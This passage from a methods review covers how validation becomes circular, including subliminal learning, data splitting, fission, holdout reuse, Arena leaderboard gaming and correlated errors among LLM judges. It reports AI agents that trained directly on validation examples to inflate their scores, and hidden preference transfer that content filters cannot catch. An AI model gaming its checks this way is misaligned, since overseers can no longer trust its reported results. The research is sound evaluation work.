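Transmission also failed under some training methods. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex that addition can be. With the Qwen prompt, wolves appeared in 1.0 percent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. They also found no transmission in Llama 3.1, and none for dolphins in Qwen.

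Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behavior. Their evidence supports this well for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there.

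According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, although later work found transfer between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects. A content filter may therefore be least reliable when developers train a model on the output of a closely related one, such as an earlier version.

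Reading the data more carefully might not help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. The paper takes this as evidence that the preference travels through patterns specific to the model's weights rather than through the meaning of the numbers. If so, the text contains nothing for a person or an AI judge to notice.

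Filtering can itself introduce the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a related technique that selects, from an existing collection, the examples that agree best with a teacher that has been given the preference. The teacher writes none of the training data. A developer who screens data with a biased model could pass on the model's bias in the same way, even if people wrote every example and each one looks harmless.

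## What fresh and held-out data repair, and how they wear out

The most familiar way to avoid circular reasoning is to apply the same check to new data, as Kurtz did with the Rorschach key. When new data are too expensive, researchers can divide the data they have, search one part freely and confirm the result on the other. Statisticians call this sample splitting. It removes any apparent success that came from luck in the search, provided the search did not use the second part.

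### A peak in half the data

In the 1980s, physicists who collided heavy atoms such as uranium and thorium saw peaks in the combined energy of the emitted electrons and positrons, which suggested an unknown particle. Franklin (1998), in *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results*, describes how physicists on a later experiment, EPOS II, tested whether the cuts, the rules for choosing which events to keep, could produce such peaks.

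The EPOS II group randomly assigned each electron–positron pair to one of two halves. In one half, they varied the cuts until a weak bump, two standard deviations above the background, became a peak of about five standard deviations. Without any search, noise would produce a peak that high at a given energy less than once in a million tries. They then applied the same cuts to the other half and found no peak.

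This proved that tuning could create a convincing peak, but not that it had created the earlier ones. EPOS II provided stronger evidence against the particle, because it collected 10 to 25 times as much data as its predecessor and could not reproduce the peaks.

Franklin also quotes the physicist Byron Roe, whose colleagues had found an unexpected signal by trying various cuts on half of their data. They froze the cuts and checked the other half, where the signal vanished. But slightly different cuts then produced a new signal in a different pair of particles. Roe advised discounting a result according to how many times anyone has checked the second half.

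Splitting the data also cannot correct for selection that happened before the split. In some of the early experiments, the physicists kept running at a given beam energy if the first data showed a bulge, and otherwise changed the energy or the target. Splitting the finished data at random would have put part of each chance bulge in both halves.

Even a proper split leaves less data for both the search and the confirmation, as Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) point out in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*. Halving the data makes the standard error 41 percent larger, so an effect three standard errors from zero in the full data will be only about 2.1 from zero in each half.

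### Selection inside each fold

Cross-validation wastes less data because it uses every example for both training and testing. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten folds, trains a model on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The average of the ten results estimates the model's accuracy.

Cross-validation works only if the analyst repeats every step that used the outcomes, including selection, within each round. Suppose there are 100 people, half of whom are good at their jobs, and 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips. The question that best predicts job performance will be right for about 66 of the 100 people. An analyst who picks that question using all 100 people and then cross-validates it will get 66 percent again, because averaging its accuracy over ten folds only recalculates the original figure.

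If the analyst instead picks the best question afresh in each round, using only the 90 people not held out, the chosen questions will average 50 percent accuracy on the held-out ten. Because the choice will often differ between rounds, this average measures the procedure for choosing a question, which does no better than guessing.

Choosing the best of several procedures by their cross-validated scores is another selection step, and it can also cause overfitting. A 2010 paper by Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot, cited in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), found that this overfitting can be as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. Nesting one cross-validation inside another solves this, because the outer test fold then plays no part in that choice either.

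### Using what selection leaves over

An analyst can sometimes use the same measurement to select and to confirm by counting only the information that selection didn't use. Fithian and colleagues give an example in which many research groups each measure one quantity, with a standard error of 1, and test it only if the reading is more than 1 away from zero. In the usual test, a reading is significant if it is more than 1.96 away from zero, which happens by chance 5 percent of the time when the true value is zero. But only 32 percent of the quantities that are truly zero are tested, so the error rate among those is 5/32, or about 16 percent. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 restores the 5 percent rate.

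Their method measures how surprising a reading is among readings that would have passed the selection. A reading of 2 has a p-value of 0.046 in the ordinary test but 0.14 once the analyst allows for selection. A reading of 3 goes from 0.003 to 0.009, so it remains good evidence. Only the distance beyond the threshold counts as evidence. A check that returns just "pass" or "fail" gives no such distance, so all 180 candidates that passed in the pool of 1,000 would get a p-value of 1.

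The method uses the data more efficiently than splitting, but the analyst has to know the exact selection rule and be able to calculate its effect. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021) object in *Data fission* that analysts routinely plot their data and remove outliers before choosing a model, steps that nobody can write down as a formula.

### Splitting a single measurement

Leiner and colleagues instead split each measurement in two by adding noise. Suppose a reading X has a bell-curve error with known variance σ². The analyst draws a random number Z from a bell curve with mean 0 and the same variance, picks a positive number τ, and calculates

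selecting part = X + τZ

confirming part = X − Z/τ

The covariance of the two parts is σ² − τ(1/τ)σ² = 0. For bell-curve variables like these, zero covariance means the parts are independent. The analyst can therefore search the selecting part in any way, including by eye, without learning anything about the luck in the confirming part. With X = 2.5, τ = 1 and a draw of Z = 0.7, the two parts are 3.2 and 1.8, and their average is the original reading.

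The price is extra noise. The error variance is (1 + τ²)σ² in the selecting part and (1 + 1/τ²)σ² in the confirming part. Take the 16 candidates from earlier, with quality and error both of variance 1. Selecting on X itself gives a winner with an expected quality of 1.25 but leaves nothing independent to confirm it with. Fission gives these results:

| τ | Winner's expected quality | Standard deviation of the error in the confirming part |
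|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

At every τ, the confirming part of the winner's data equals the winner's expected quality on average. A small τ makes selection more accurate but the measurement of the winner less precise, and a large τ does the reverse. Setting τ to 1 is equivalent to splitting a large sample in half. Fission is therefore most useful when there is no sample to split, or when a few unusual data points matter so much that the analyst wants them in both parts.

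*Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) emphasizes that the method depends on knowing the error variance. A wrong value can introduce a large bias. Suppose all 16 candidates have a quality of 0 and the true error variance is 4, but the analyst believes it is 1 and draws Z with variance 1. With τ = 1, the two parts are correlated, and the winner's confirming part averages 2.37 instead of 0.

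Other kinds of data need different recipes. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random events, the analyst can flip a coin to decide which part each event goes into, much as EPOS II did. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, note that the original paper's recipes gave fully independent parts only for bell-curve and Poisson data, and they describe recipes that do so for a wide range of distributions. For a single pass-or-fail verdict, Leiner and colleagues offer a weaker version, in which the second part depends on the first in a known way.

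### The error that comes back

None of these methods removes a systematic error in the check. Suppose each reading is the sum of quality, a lasting bias such as a judge's preference for confident answers, and random error, each with variance 1. If the analyst uses fission with τ = 1 to choose among 16 candidates, the winner's expected quality is 0.88. Its bias also averages 0.88 and is present in both parts, so the confirming part averages 1.77, as would a completely fresh reading.

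ORANGE, another group searching for the heavy-atom particle, made an error of this kind. It reported a peak of 6.5 standard deviations, but later found that it had calculated the background incorrectly. A better calculation reduced the peak to at most 3.4. Splitting the data would not have exposed the mistake, because the group would have used the same faulty method on both halves.

### How a holdout set wears out

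Held-out data also lose their value when people keep reusing them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. An imaginary analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63 percent on both sets but 50 percent on new data.

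About 500 of the 10,000 variables will pass this double test by chance. Each one predicts the holdout labels slightly better than a coin flip, and these small advantages add up, as they did for Cureton's tags. The holdout set can't give a fair measure of the classifier's accuracy because the analyst had already used it, along with the training set, to choose the variables. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validating the correlations would not have helped.

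How people reuse the data matters as much as how often. If the analyst had tested 1,000 fixed, worthless classifiers on the same 10,000 examples and reported the best, its measured accuracy would have been only about 51.6 percent. Building a classifier from earlier answers inflated the measured accuracy far more than picking the best of a list would have.

The remedy in the paper, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst may study the training set freely and submit queries, such as a classifier's accuracy. The algorithm starts with a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and adds a little random noise to T. For each query, it does the following:

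1. If the budget is zero, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise, it calculates the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It compares the difference with the noisy threshold, after adding new noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average, and the budget stays the same.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

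An analyst whose results hold up on the holdout set therefore learns almost nothing else about it. An analyst who overfits gets a corrected figure, with enough noise added to hide the quirks of individual examples, and each correction uses up part of the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the answers are close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

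With Thresholdout, the analyst in the noise experiment no longer overfitted, and still found a good classifier when 20 of the variables did predict the label. But the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. By the paper's formula, with a budget of ten, it takes about 17 million holdout examples to guarantee 1,000 answers to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that reuse can be made safe in principle than for deciding how large a test set should be.

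### Years of reuse on ImageNet and Kaggle

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years without such protection, and the damage was smaller than the theory would suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two widely used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. If researchers had gained their improvements by tuning to the old images, the newer models should have lost their lead on the new ones. The drop more likely came from slight differences between the new images and the old.

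Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, which covers more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their progress on a public ranking throughout, but a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

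Test set size explains part of this. ImageNet's public test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error for a model that is 75 percent accurate is about 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the excess would be about 6 points. Models also tend to make similar mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the highest one inflates the result less.

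Another explanation is that successful methods are simple, so they contain little information about the test set. Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI agents that spent up to several hundred rounds improving models on eight tasks. The agents saw only a validation score, and their results on untouched data stayed close to it. They did just as well when the only feedback was whether each model beat the previous best. Only about 14 million sequences of feedback over 50 attempts can end in a seventh improvement, few enough to limit overfitting. For 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin of error grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

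But when the researchers gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs, some trained on the examples directly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on untouched data. A fresh agent that received only a short description of the method, without the validation data, failed to reproduce the validation result in all 38 of these cases and in only 6 of the other 64. This check is useful for detecting a worn-out test set, although the study used a single family of AI models.

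In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) compared 36,000 models on five benchmarks. For each type of model, they tried 30 random settings and chose the best on either a validation set or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but the effect was mild compared with other sources of randomness. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned this way, but the comparison became unfair when only some were. The study tested random settings, so its findings may not hold for a search that learns from each result. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that one automatic optimizer raised an AI agent's score on a fixed set of tasks but had weak or even negative effects on new ones.

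### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, was the subject of a dispute over whether all developers had the same advantage. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a few large developers had been privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer.

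To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also simulated the practice but reported the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.

Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the simulation had used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would fade as new votes came in. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argued that a developer who finds a truly better variant is using the leaderboard as intended, and that only the part of the gain due to noise is a bias.

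The operators are right about that distinction, and probably about the rough size of the noise. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so the standard error after n votes against equally good opponents is about 347/√n points. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and the best of 27 identical models would gain about 13 points by chance. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is also unremarkable, given margins of about 20 points on each. But this doesn't refute the criticism, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores is exploiting this ordinary noise.

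Later work suggests that small gains matter. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that submitting copies of a model can help the submitter even if voters behave exactly as the Arena's statistical model assumes, because each copy is another chance to score high by luck. They note that the top model beat the twentieth only 58 percent of the time. That is a lead of 56 points over 19 places, or about 3 points per place, so even 11 points could be worth three or four places. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a higher estimate of the gain from 27 variants, at 32 to 56 points. But those figures come from only 4,676 matches in total, while the median model had 3,464 votes of its own at launch.

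Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, so a lucky score for an extra copy can't help the developer. The Arena uses fresh data instead. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private testing of several variants, but marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. The policy doesn't state that the earlier votes are dropped. If they stay in the average, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes will shrink to about 5.5 points after another 3,000 and to about 1 after another 27,000.

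Fresh votes can't correct for a model built to please the voters. In April 2025, the Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison 2025). Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a test of similar prompts from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. The Arena objected that this test uses an AI judge instead of human votes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. If so, more votes from the same users would only measure persuasiveness more precisely.

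## Independent checks, controls and attempts to refute

A judge that scores a confident tone higher will also do so on new data, so removing that error requires a different check. That check helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

In the pool of 1,000, 90 good candidates and 90 bad ones passed the first check. Suppose a second check passes 90 percent of these good candidates but 60 percent of the bad ones. That leaves 81 good and 54 bad, so 60 percent of the remaining candidates are good. An independent check would have left 81 good and only 9 bad, so 90 percent would have been good.

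Testing the second check by itself might not reveal the problem. The check could pass 54 of the 90 bad candidates that passed the first check and 36 of the other 810. That is 90 of the 900 bad candidates, a false-positive rate of 10 percent, so a developer who tried the check on randomly chosen bad candidates would expect a likelihood ratio of 9. Among candidates that passed the first check, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5.

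Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases in which two checks both accept a false claim. If the checks have false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, 54 of the 900 bad candidates (6 percent) pass both checks, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the checks' errors. With a correlation of 0.25, 29 bad candidates would pass both, and 73 percent of the remaining candidates would be good. The number of false claims that pass both checks therefore depends on how correlated their errors are as well as how accurate each check is. Two checks with false-positive rates of 10 and 5 percent will both accept 0.5 percent of false claims if their errors are independent, but up to 5 percent if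 the first check accepts every false claim that the stricter one accepts.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models share many errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all of the 37 models it tested got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent across the 160 questions.

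Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. The rate was 60 percent among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent expected by chance, and 42 percent among 349 models on another, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

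Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key for a question is wrong, every model that answers the question correctly will be marked wrong, and this will happen most often to accurate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be right or wrong together on 82 percent of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure is therefore

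(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy were more similar to comparably accurate models from other developers. The questions' difficulty explained little of this trend.

All nine judges in the study by Goel and colleagues also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 percent, compared with 51 percent for Llama). This is a correlation, and proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar without making it less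 capable.

A larger panel adds less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

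The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if they were independent.

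These error rates are high because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes.

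Choosing a second check from another family doesn't reliably reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read the verdicts of 15 open models from their activations. With one type of probe, errors were less correlated between families than within them (0.26 compared with 0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9 percent compared with 9.8). With another type, false agreement was slightly higher between families. This is because the p₁p₂ term in the formula depends only on the error rates, and it made up about half of all false agreement in these data. A more accurate second check may therefore be better than a less similar one. Training the two probes on separate halves of the data also left false agreement unchanged, so splitting the data doesn't replace finding a different check.

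### Measuring the overlap

The most direct way to measure dependence between the checks is to take bad candidates that passed the first check and count how many pass the second. Someone has to establish which candidates are bad. In the running example, labeling 100 of the 180 candidates would yield about 50 bad ones. If 30 of those passed the second check, the estimated pass rate would be 60 percent, give or take about 14 points, which is precise enough to reject the 10 percent expected if the checks were independent.

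Gorbett and colleagues also can prove that models share some errors without using labels. They pair statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements is false. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on false agreement, which they call the consistency floor.

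Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in 10. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the floor is 6 percent. In the other 4, both reject the true statement. Without labels, those 4 look the same as pairs that both models got right, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts can tell them apart without extra assumptions. A model that never contradicts itself can therefore have a floor of zero and still be wrong about many pairs. For written verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30 to 78 percent of the false agreement, depending on the dataset.

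Rerunning a judge with the same instructions measures only its random error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) mentions a pilot in which a judge gave each of 20 responses the same score on two runs. Those scores might still have depended on the wording of the instructions. To measure this source of error, the paper recommends rewording the instructions while keeping the responses fixed, and warns that three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

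### Agreement compared with outside evidence

Panels are good at canceling errors that differ between judges. Zhu and colleagues did this with no more scores than a single judge would give, by rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers and lenient and strict judges cancel out in the average. On a general conversation benchmark, with five scores per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about which model was best in 51 percent of simulated runs. Rotation reduced this to 20 percent. The panel also corrected for the apparent favoritism of one judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, which had tied itself for first place but was ranked last by the panel as a whole.

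But this comparison treats the panel's average as the correct answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that an error common to all the judges can't be detected from their scores and disagreements without outside evidence or a further assumption. Averaging judges with strongly correlated biases makes the panel's verdicts much more consistent but hardly more accurate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 cuts random noise to 29 percent of one evaluator's, but removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

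Explanations of features have the same problem. *DECODE* had three language models explain each of 16,384 autoencoder features, scored every explanation in three ways, and treated agreement as a sign of reliability. All three models worked from passages that activated the feature, so they could easily make the same mistake, such as writing "animal" for a feature that responds only to pets. When the researchers applied fixed cutoffs to the scores and other automatic measurements, 58 percent of the features they considered noisy, with no coherent pattern, were classified as well explained.

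The researchers then had three experts examine some of the features and used a classifier to extend each expert's judgments to the rest. Measured against reference labels, with 1 as a perfect score, the automatic cutoffs scored 0.36, single experts scored 0.37 to 0.41 with the classifier's labels included, and the three experts combined scored 0.62. Combining the experts helped mainly because it replaced the classifier's labels with human ones, since the labels that single experts assigned by hand already scored 0.60 to 0.65. The reference labels are also uncertain, because they came from one of the researchers working with a language model. The order of work mattered too. One expert read the explanations' points of agreement before looking at the passages and later reversed three labels, a problem *DECODE* attributes to anchoring on the consensus.

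A check based on documents or outcomes uses information other than the judges' opinions. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluate computer-written reports by generating questions from source documents and counting how many each report answers. They compared their ranking of 59 systems with one based on human-written questions. The agreement, where 1 means identical order, was 0.73 when Claude wrote the questions and 0.32 when Llama did.

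Ten of the systems had used Llama to plan their reports around similar questions, and their scores were highly inflated when Llama also wrote the test. Li and colleagues credit both grounding the questions in documents and changing the model family with preventing this. But the Llama version also took its questions from documents, so grounding alone was not enough. Llama may also have written worse questions. The two versions did equally well, at 0.505, when people both wrote the reference questions and scored the reports.

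Outcomes are stronger evidence when they are available. Running a program can expose a bug that every judge missed, as the unit tests did in Zhou's experiment. Tests can still be incomplete and documents can be wrong, but those errors may differ from the ones that made the candidates look good to a judge.

### Synthetic copies as negative controls

A negative control applies the same analysis to something that can't have the property in question, as Méloux and colleagues did with randomized networks. The model-X knockoffs method creates such a control for every feature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used this method to look for features that help predict whether a film review is positive.

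The features came from a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 review sentences. This first selection didn't use the review labels, so it wasn't circular, but the results don't extend to the features it left out. Enkhbayar then made a synthetic copy of each feature, again without using the labels. With X as the table of activations, centered on zero, and Σ as the matrix of covariances between features, the copies are

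X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + random noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and S is a diagonal matrix that sets how far the copies differ from their originals. The copies relate to one another, and to the other original features, in the same way the originals do. If the features have variance 1 and are unrelated, a copy is almost entirely new noise and has a correlation of only 0.05 with its original. If there are just two features, with a correlation of 0.9, each copy has a correlation of 0.8 with its original, which makes it hard for the original to do noticeably better.

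The next step is to fit a single model that predicts the label from all 1,024 columns. A feature's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. If the feature adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method chooses the lowest threshold t for which

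(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false, at or below 10 percent. In the experiment, 129 of the 512 features passed, so at most 11 others could have had equally large negative scores.

The guarantee depends on how well the copies match the real features. Enkhbayar generated them as if activations followed a bell curve, but an autoencoder feature is exactly zero on many inputs, and its copy almost never is. Rerunning the procedure with shuffled review labels is one way to test it, because any feature that passes is then a false discovery.

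Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent of the features carry no relevant signal doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not misses, and can easily reject a useful feature that largely duplicates another. Enkhbayar also interprets large negative scores as signs of misleading features, although under the method's assumptions such scores arise by chance. A feature that passes may respond only to the word "terrible". That word does predict a bad review, so ruling out this explanation requires a different control, such as inserting the word into unrelated text.

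### Varying the analyst's choices

Another way to test a result is to repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a network that researchers identify as responsible for some behavior. The behavior here was GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

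Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable a connection and how to score the result, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The early layers contributed most in the most common statement (41 percent of the total) and the late layers in the second most common (28 percent), so an analyst who tried only one combination could have reported either.

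Disagreement fell only to 59.4 percent when the same scoring measure was used throughout. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for random sets of connections, so the circuits did contain some information.

These percentages don't measure how strongly the evidence supports each explanation. One scoring measure accounted for a quarter of the combinations but produced 52 percent of the circuits, because the other measures usually failed to find one. Even complete agreement would not have ruled out an error common to every option, such as a bug in the software library they all used. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

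### Predictions made in advance

Varying the settings shows how much freedom an analyst has. Preregistration limits that freedom by having researchers record their predictions, methods and criteria for success before they see the results. Mahale fixed the thresholds before the main run and wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. A small trial had already shown that some scoring measures would discard many more circuits than others, and Mahale disclosed this before finalizing the plan.

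The main prediction, that statements would differ in more than 20 percent of pairs, held easily. Another prediction, that real circuits would be indistinguishable from random ones in this respect, failed, and Mahale reported the failure. Mahale also set the success and failure criteria for a replication on Pythia-160M before running any of it.

Preregistration doesn't make a poor measure better. Mahale had also preregistered a prediction that the statements would disagree more often than the circuits' actual answers did, by more than 10 percentage points. The overall difference was 33 points, so the prediction counted as a success. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the difference did not exceed 10 points at six of ten sizes, and at five of those six it was in the opposite direction. The overall figure came largely from mixing circuits of different sizes. The same-size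 comparison was more informative, although it was not one of the registered tests.

### Cases where a claim would probably fail

A prediction is a better test if it would probably fail when the claim is false. Suppose someone suspects that the 90 bad candidates passed the first check because they sounded confident. They could test this by rewriting all 180 candidates in a hesitant tone, without changing the content, and running the check again. If the suspicion is right, most of the bad candidates should now fail and most of the good ones should still pass. If both groups pass as often as before, tone was not the reason, and the 50 percent estimate stands.

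Li and colleagues ran a similar test of their evaluation method. Agreement between two rankings can be high just because both put obviously weak systems at the bottom. They cite earlier work in which agreement for another automatic method fell from 0.89 for 75 systems to 0.51 for the top 20. They therefore repeated their own comparison on only 12 systems, using the one each team had marked as its highest priority. Agreement stayed about the same, at 0.75. This is encouraging, but 12 systems is a small sample, and a team's highest-priority system isn't always a strong one.

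A failed search for counterexamples is strong evidence for a claim only if the search would probably have found one had the claim been false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be false as true. If the search would find a counterexample to a false claim 80 percent of the time, finding none lowers the probability that the claim is false to 17 percent. If it would find one only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 44 percent. Researchers can estimate this detection rate by planting known errors and counting how many the search catches. They also need randomly chosen cases to measure how often the claim fails in ordinary use, because cases chosen for difficulty exaggerate the failure rate.

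### The designs compared

Most of these designs can be combined, and the cheaper ones mainly deal with luck.

| Design | Error it removes | Error it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same check on new data | Luck in the selection | Systematic error in the check | New measurements |
| Splitting the data | Luck in the search | Systematic error, and selection before the split | Less data for each step |
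| Nested cross-validation | Luck in choosing a procedure | Systematic error | Many training runs |
| Correcting for a known selection rule | False significance due to selection | Systematic error, and choices nobody recorded | An exact rule, and weaker evidence |
| Fission | Luck in the selection | Systematic error, and bias if the assumed noise is wrong | More noise in both parts |
| Thresholdout | Overfitting to a reused holdout set | Systematic error | A very large holdout set |
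| Panel of judges | Random error and individual biases | Errors the judges share | More judge calls, unless the judges rotate |
| Second, different check | Errors that only the first check makes | Errors that both make | Labeled failures to measure the overlap |
| Documents or outcomes | Errors of opinion that judges share | Wrong sources, incomplete tests and faulty matching | Sources, tests or expert time |
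| Knockoffs | Chance associations | Misleading cues that do predict the label, and poorly matched copies | Labeled data, and some missed features |
| Varying analysis choices | Dependence on one arbitrary setting | Errors common to all the settings | Up to thousands of runs |
| Preregistration | Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | Poor measures and easy predictions | Planning, and less freedom to adapt |
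| Attempts to refute | The rival explanations tested | Rival explanations nobody thought of | Expert effort, and no estimate of the usual failure rate |
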